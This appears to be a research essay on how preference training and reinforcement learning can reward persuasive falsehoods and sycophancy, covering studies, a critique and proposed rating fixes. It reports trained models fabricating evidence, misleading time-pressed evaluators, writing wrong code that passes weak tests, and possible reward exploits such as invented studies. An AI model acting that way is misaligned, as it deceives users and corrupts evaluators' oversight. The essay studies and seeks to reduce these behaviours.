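Choosing among 12 replies can only find what a model already tends to say, but reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of reply common. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models on records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model played the prosecutor and could use only a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

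When a juror began with a 10% probability of convicting, the smaller model raised that probability over three rounds by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when trying to sell a house or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on.

Fabrication and ordinary logical argument were both among the tactics associated with the largest changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could increase the use of whichever tactic the model found first. Penalising the model for misleading tactics cut their use by more than half, but its persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter.

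Training also made the models worse at recognising that their own fabricated claims were false. The researchers tried to fix this by teaching the models to detect fabrications, which they learned to do almost perfectly. But the models kept using misleading tactics about as often as before, presumably because the reward for using them had not changed.

These results all come from language models interacting with each other. A human juror might notice an invented witness sooner, or become suspicious after several startling claims. The same model also played the juror and counted the fabrications. The sixfold increase therefore shows what a model can learn when it is trained to persuade a credulous juror, and may overstate what would happen with people.

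The pattern also appears when models are rewarded for satisfying people instead of changing their beliefs. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, more than 80% of replies earned the top rating after preference training, but on political questions vague qualifiers increased by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%.

### Training for judges with little time

The best-known evidence with human judges comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write short programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes to judge each program.

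Evaluators approved more of the models' responses after training, but the models were barely more accurate. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong response as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, with a preference model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a preference model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
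| Programs, with two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more believable statistics, quoted selectively and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and tended to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote, even when the code was wrong. Nobody had told either model to deceive, and Wen and colleagues concluded that standard preference training could produce this behaviour by itself.

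That conclusion now looks doubtful. For their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The preference model that scored the answers was not given the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the preference model couldn't reward it for doing so, so it could only learn how to sound right.

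Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used the Chatbot Arena preference model, but gave both models the passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. The new language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement.

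They did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the better model's remaining mistakes would also have become more convincing. They tested only one of the three set-ups, although the other question-answering set-up has the same flaw. In the programming task, training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a less serious flaw that could still have affected the results.

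Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check a long source in the time they have. The published paper doesn't mention this, and its claim to have used a standard set-up is hard to defend. But the problem is real, because a rater who compares two paragraphs about vaccine safety is in much the same position as the preference model that was never given the passage.

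## Which ways of collecting ratings would make explaining a hard truth pay?

Developers who don't want to reward whatever sounds most convincing could change who rates, which comparisons count most, how they calculate the score, when people rate or what they measure. A change will teach a model to explain hard truths only if it makes an explained correction score higher than both agreement and polite evasion. Developers could combine any of these changes with prompting a preference model to value truth or requiring approval across political lines.

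### Should people rate answers to their own questions?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference training makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. A user who has just stated a misconception presumably believes it and may choose the response that matches it. Independent raters may not share the belief, though some may still favour agreement because it seems kind to the user.

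Suppose raters who hold a misconception choose agreement over an explained correction 80% of the time, and other raters do so 30% of the time (these numbers are invented). If users rate responses to their own misconceptions, they choose agreement in 80% of comparisons. If independent raters judge the responses instead, the percentage depends on how many of them hold the misconception.

| Independent raters who hold the misconception | How often agreement wins |
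| --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 65% |

Independent raters therefore help least with counterintuitive truths, which most people get wrong. The crowd-workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment rated independently but still sometimes preferred a convincing argument for a hard misconception over the truth.

Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly, but the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues contains a hint in its favour. On Chatbot Arena, where users rate their own conversations, the tilt towards the more agreeable response rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, where crowd-workers only play the user, it fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. Perhaps people want agreement more when the stakes are their own, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

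Another result suggests caution about raters who only imagine being the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic responses made people more convinced that they were right in a conflict, by 2.04 points when they imagined being the user and by 1.04 points when they discussed a conflict of their own. These figures measure what people concluded, though, not which response they preferred.

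Researchers could start testing the conjecture with existing data. In the Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the same people chose among responses to prompts they were given and to prompts they wrote. But the two sets of prompts may cover different topics. A better test would have the user and an outsider rate the same responses, as researchers did for conversational style in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025).

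### Balancing the comparisons

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, then reweighting them so that the data don't reward agreement when the user needs a correction. They point out that a dataset full of valid claims can rightly reward agreement and still teach a model that agreement is good in general.

In an invented dataset, the user is right in 80 comparisons out of 100, and raters choose the agreeing response in 90% of those. In the other 20, the user is wrong, and raters choose agreement 30% of the time. Raters therefore choose agreement 78% of the time overall, and a preference model that can't distinguish the two situations learns to score it 1.27 points higher, even when the user is wrong. Giving both situations equal total weight cuts the lead to 0.41 points. Giving the mistaken claims twice the total weight of the valid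 ones would remove the lead, but the model would then no longer favor agreement when the user is right.

Ideally, the extra weight would lead the preference model to learn the difference between the two situations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on reweighted data, so we don't know whether it would.

Reweighting also can't help when raters prefer the worse answer. Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral claims, and giving those comparisons more weight would make a model more sycophantic. A developer could delete them instead, but that would replace the raters' judgement with an automated grader's, and the grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues sometimes flagged unwarranted agreement where most people didn't.

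Some common ways of cleaning data might remove useful comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days. They picked the same response in 73.9% of cases where their preference had been strong, but only 58.6% where it had been slight, so the researchers tested their models on the strong preferences alone. Raters may only slightly prefer an explanation of a hard misconception, so the same filter, if applied to training data, could discard the comparisons that would teach a model to explain.

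An audit limited to ratings would also miss other likely sources of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues scored training data by how strongly it activated a model's internal representation of sycophancy. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers, not ratings. Training that comes after the ratings can also make a model more sycophantic. One model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time before preference training, 81.8% after it, and 93.5% after a final stage that used verifiable rewards.

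### Subtracting points for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the score itself. When a user states a false belief, the developer replaces the reward r with

r − λA,

where A is again 1 for agreement and 0 for anything else. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)).

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the untrained model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average among its other responses.

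In the earlier example with three kinds of reply, agreement had a reward of 2.94, so m₁ is 19 at β = 1. The other replies were explanations (5% of all replies, e^r ≈ 23.2) and bare denials (70%, e^r = 1), so m₀ = (0.05 × 23.2 + 0.70 × 1) / 0.75 ≈ 2.48 and λ = ln(19/2.48) ≈ 2.04. With this penalty, the trained model agrees 25% of the time instead of 72%, and explains 47% of the time instead of 18%. At β = 10, a penalty of only 0.07 is enough, because heavy optimisation already favours the explanation.

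The result is less encouraging if the model can also change the subject. The next table uses the earlier example with evasion, and assumes β = 1 and raters who often fall for the false belief.

| Penalty | Agreement | Explanation | Evasion | Denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 13% | 32% | 3% |
| 1.17 on agreement (the smallest sufficient) | 25% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Very large, on agreement | 0% | 26% | 67% | 7% |
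| 2 on both agreement and evasion | 26% | 46% | 16% | 12% |

If the developer penalises only agreement, all the other responses become more common by the same proportion, so evasion remains about two and a half times as common as explanation. To favour explanation, the developer has to penalise evasion as well.

Both penalties require a program that detects when the user is wrong and when a response goes along with the error. Suppose a gardener asks how to double her worms by cutting them up, and the chatbot tells her to use a clean spade and keep both halves moist. She will reasonably infer that both halves live, though the chatbot never says so. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a detector may confuse neutrality with soft endorsement, and that a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its errors.

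People also find it hard to judge whether a response is sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), three annotators labelled responses to personal dilemmas as sycophantic or not. Pairs of annotators agreed 75.2% of the time on average, and GPT-4o matched the majority label 81.5% of the time.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried a version of the penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy from a preference model's internal activity, and subtracted its output from the reward. Then they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As they sampled more responses and kept the one with the highest reward, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the ordinary reward and less under the corrected one. But they tested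 only this selection method, known as best-of-N, with up to 32 samples, and they didn't test whether the penalty helps when a model corrects a misconception. They also warn that probes can be brittle.

A penalty applied too often would teach a model to contradict users who are right. Researchers can test for this by measuring how often the model accepts a user's valid correction, as *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) does.

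### Rating after the outcome is known

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences the guess. In another version of their simulated shop, Liang and colleagues therefore let the rater see the outcome first. A simulated customer decides whether to buy, a language model simulates what the customer then discovers, and the rater chooses between two conversations only afterwards. Raising false hopes no longer improves the chatbot's ratings, because what the chatbot says can't change what the product does.

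Researchers trained one copy of a small model on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, then had 200 people shop with one or the other.

| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the customer's decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
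| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they found out what they had bought. However, a language model again supplied the ratings used in training. The benefit also carried over only slightly to a general sycophancy test, where the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.667 (lower is better).

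Many misconceptions have no outcome that the believer would notice. A gardener who cuts her worms in half, expecting each half to live, will eventually find dead tails, but nobody comes to harm by thinking that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun. And one vaccinated child can't show a parent whether vaccines cause autism. Simulating the outcomes doesn't fully solve this. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulated outcome do little harm, since the chatbot can't influence them. But if the simulation wrongly predicts two healthy worms, the rater will reward the chatbot for agreeing with the gardener.

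For beliefs like these, developers could have raters check the claim before choosing, which should reduce the reward for convincing falsehoods. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people became much harder to mislead when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. But when raters already know the answer, their choices are weak evidence of what would persuade a believer. They might even prefer a bare denial because it is shorter.

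Checking also takes time, so a developer might be able to check only some of the ratings. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that could help a developer get more out of the checked ratings. The researchers told a model during training how strict each evaluator was, then told it at test time that a strict evaluator was judging. Its rate of sycophantic errors was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. The results varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 15.8 points), so a developer couldn't count on such a large improvement.

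### Testing what people believe afterwards

A developer could also measure what people believe, as psychologists do, instead of asking which response they like. People who hold a misconception would rate how strongly they believe it, read one response, and rate their belief again immediately and a few weeks later. The reward would be how much further they had moved towards the truth than similar people who read something unrelated. An evasive response would score about zero, and one that agreed with the misconception might score below zero. An explanation that people remembered would score higher than one they forgot.

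No one seems to have published an attempt to train a model this way. Hackenburg and colleagues selected replies for their predicted effect on people's opinions, and Wei and colleagues rewarded changes in a simulated juror's belief, but neither team rewarded movement towards the truth.

Some evidence suggests that such a test would give different results from approval ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. When simulated users pressed it to change its answers to TruthfulQA questions, it was 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. Yet the human participants found it less respectful and less satisfying than the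 other three versions.

People were about equally likely to change their opinions whichever version they talked to, but the accurate version was more likely than the ordinary one to leave them less confident. A developer who trained on satisfaction ratings would have penalised the accurate version, while one who counted changes of opinion would have seen little difference. The study can't show whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, because these policy questions have no agreed right answer.

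Belief tests would require many people because each person can give only one clean result per misconception, and individual changes are noisy. Suppose that one explanation lowers belief by 5 points more than another on a 100-point scale, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points. If a different believer reads each explanation, the better explanation comes out ahead only 56% of the time. Raising that to 75% takes about 23 believers per explanation.

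Raters for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour. At $28, if each believer spends seven minutes including the follow-up, that one comparison costs about $150, plus the cost of finding believers. An ordinary rater who took three minutes would cost $1.40. Preference models can learn from noisy comparisons, so a developer could use fewer believers per pair. A still cheaper option would be to run belief tests on 200 pairs, for about $30,000, and see whether ordinary raters choose the explanations that work.

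A model could exploit this reward in several ways. It could invent a study in which scientists cut 10,000 earthworms in half and every tail died. This might persuade people as well as real evidence would, so the developer would still need a separate reward for accuracy. The model could also tell people that no worm can regrow anything, which would correct the belief that an earthworm cut in half becomes two worms but create a false belief about planarians. Questions about related facts would reveal that error. If every claim in the test were false, a model could score well by making people doubt everything, so the test would need true claims too.

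The most serious risk is that the developer has the wrong answer. If a developer used verdicts from a fact-checking system like the one built by Han and colleagues to decide which changes of belief to reward, the model would learn to persuade people of the system's errors. It would also be rewarded if people still believed those errors at the follow-up weeks later.
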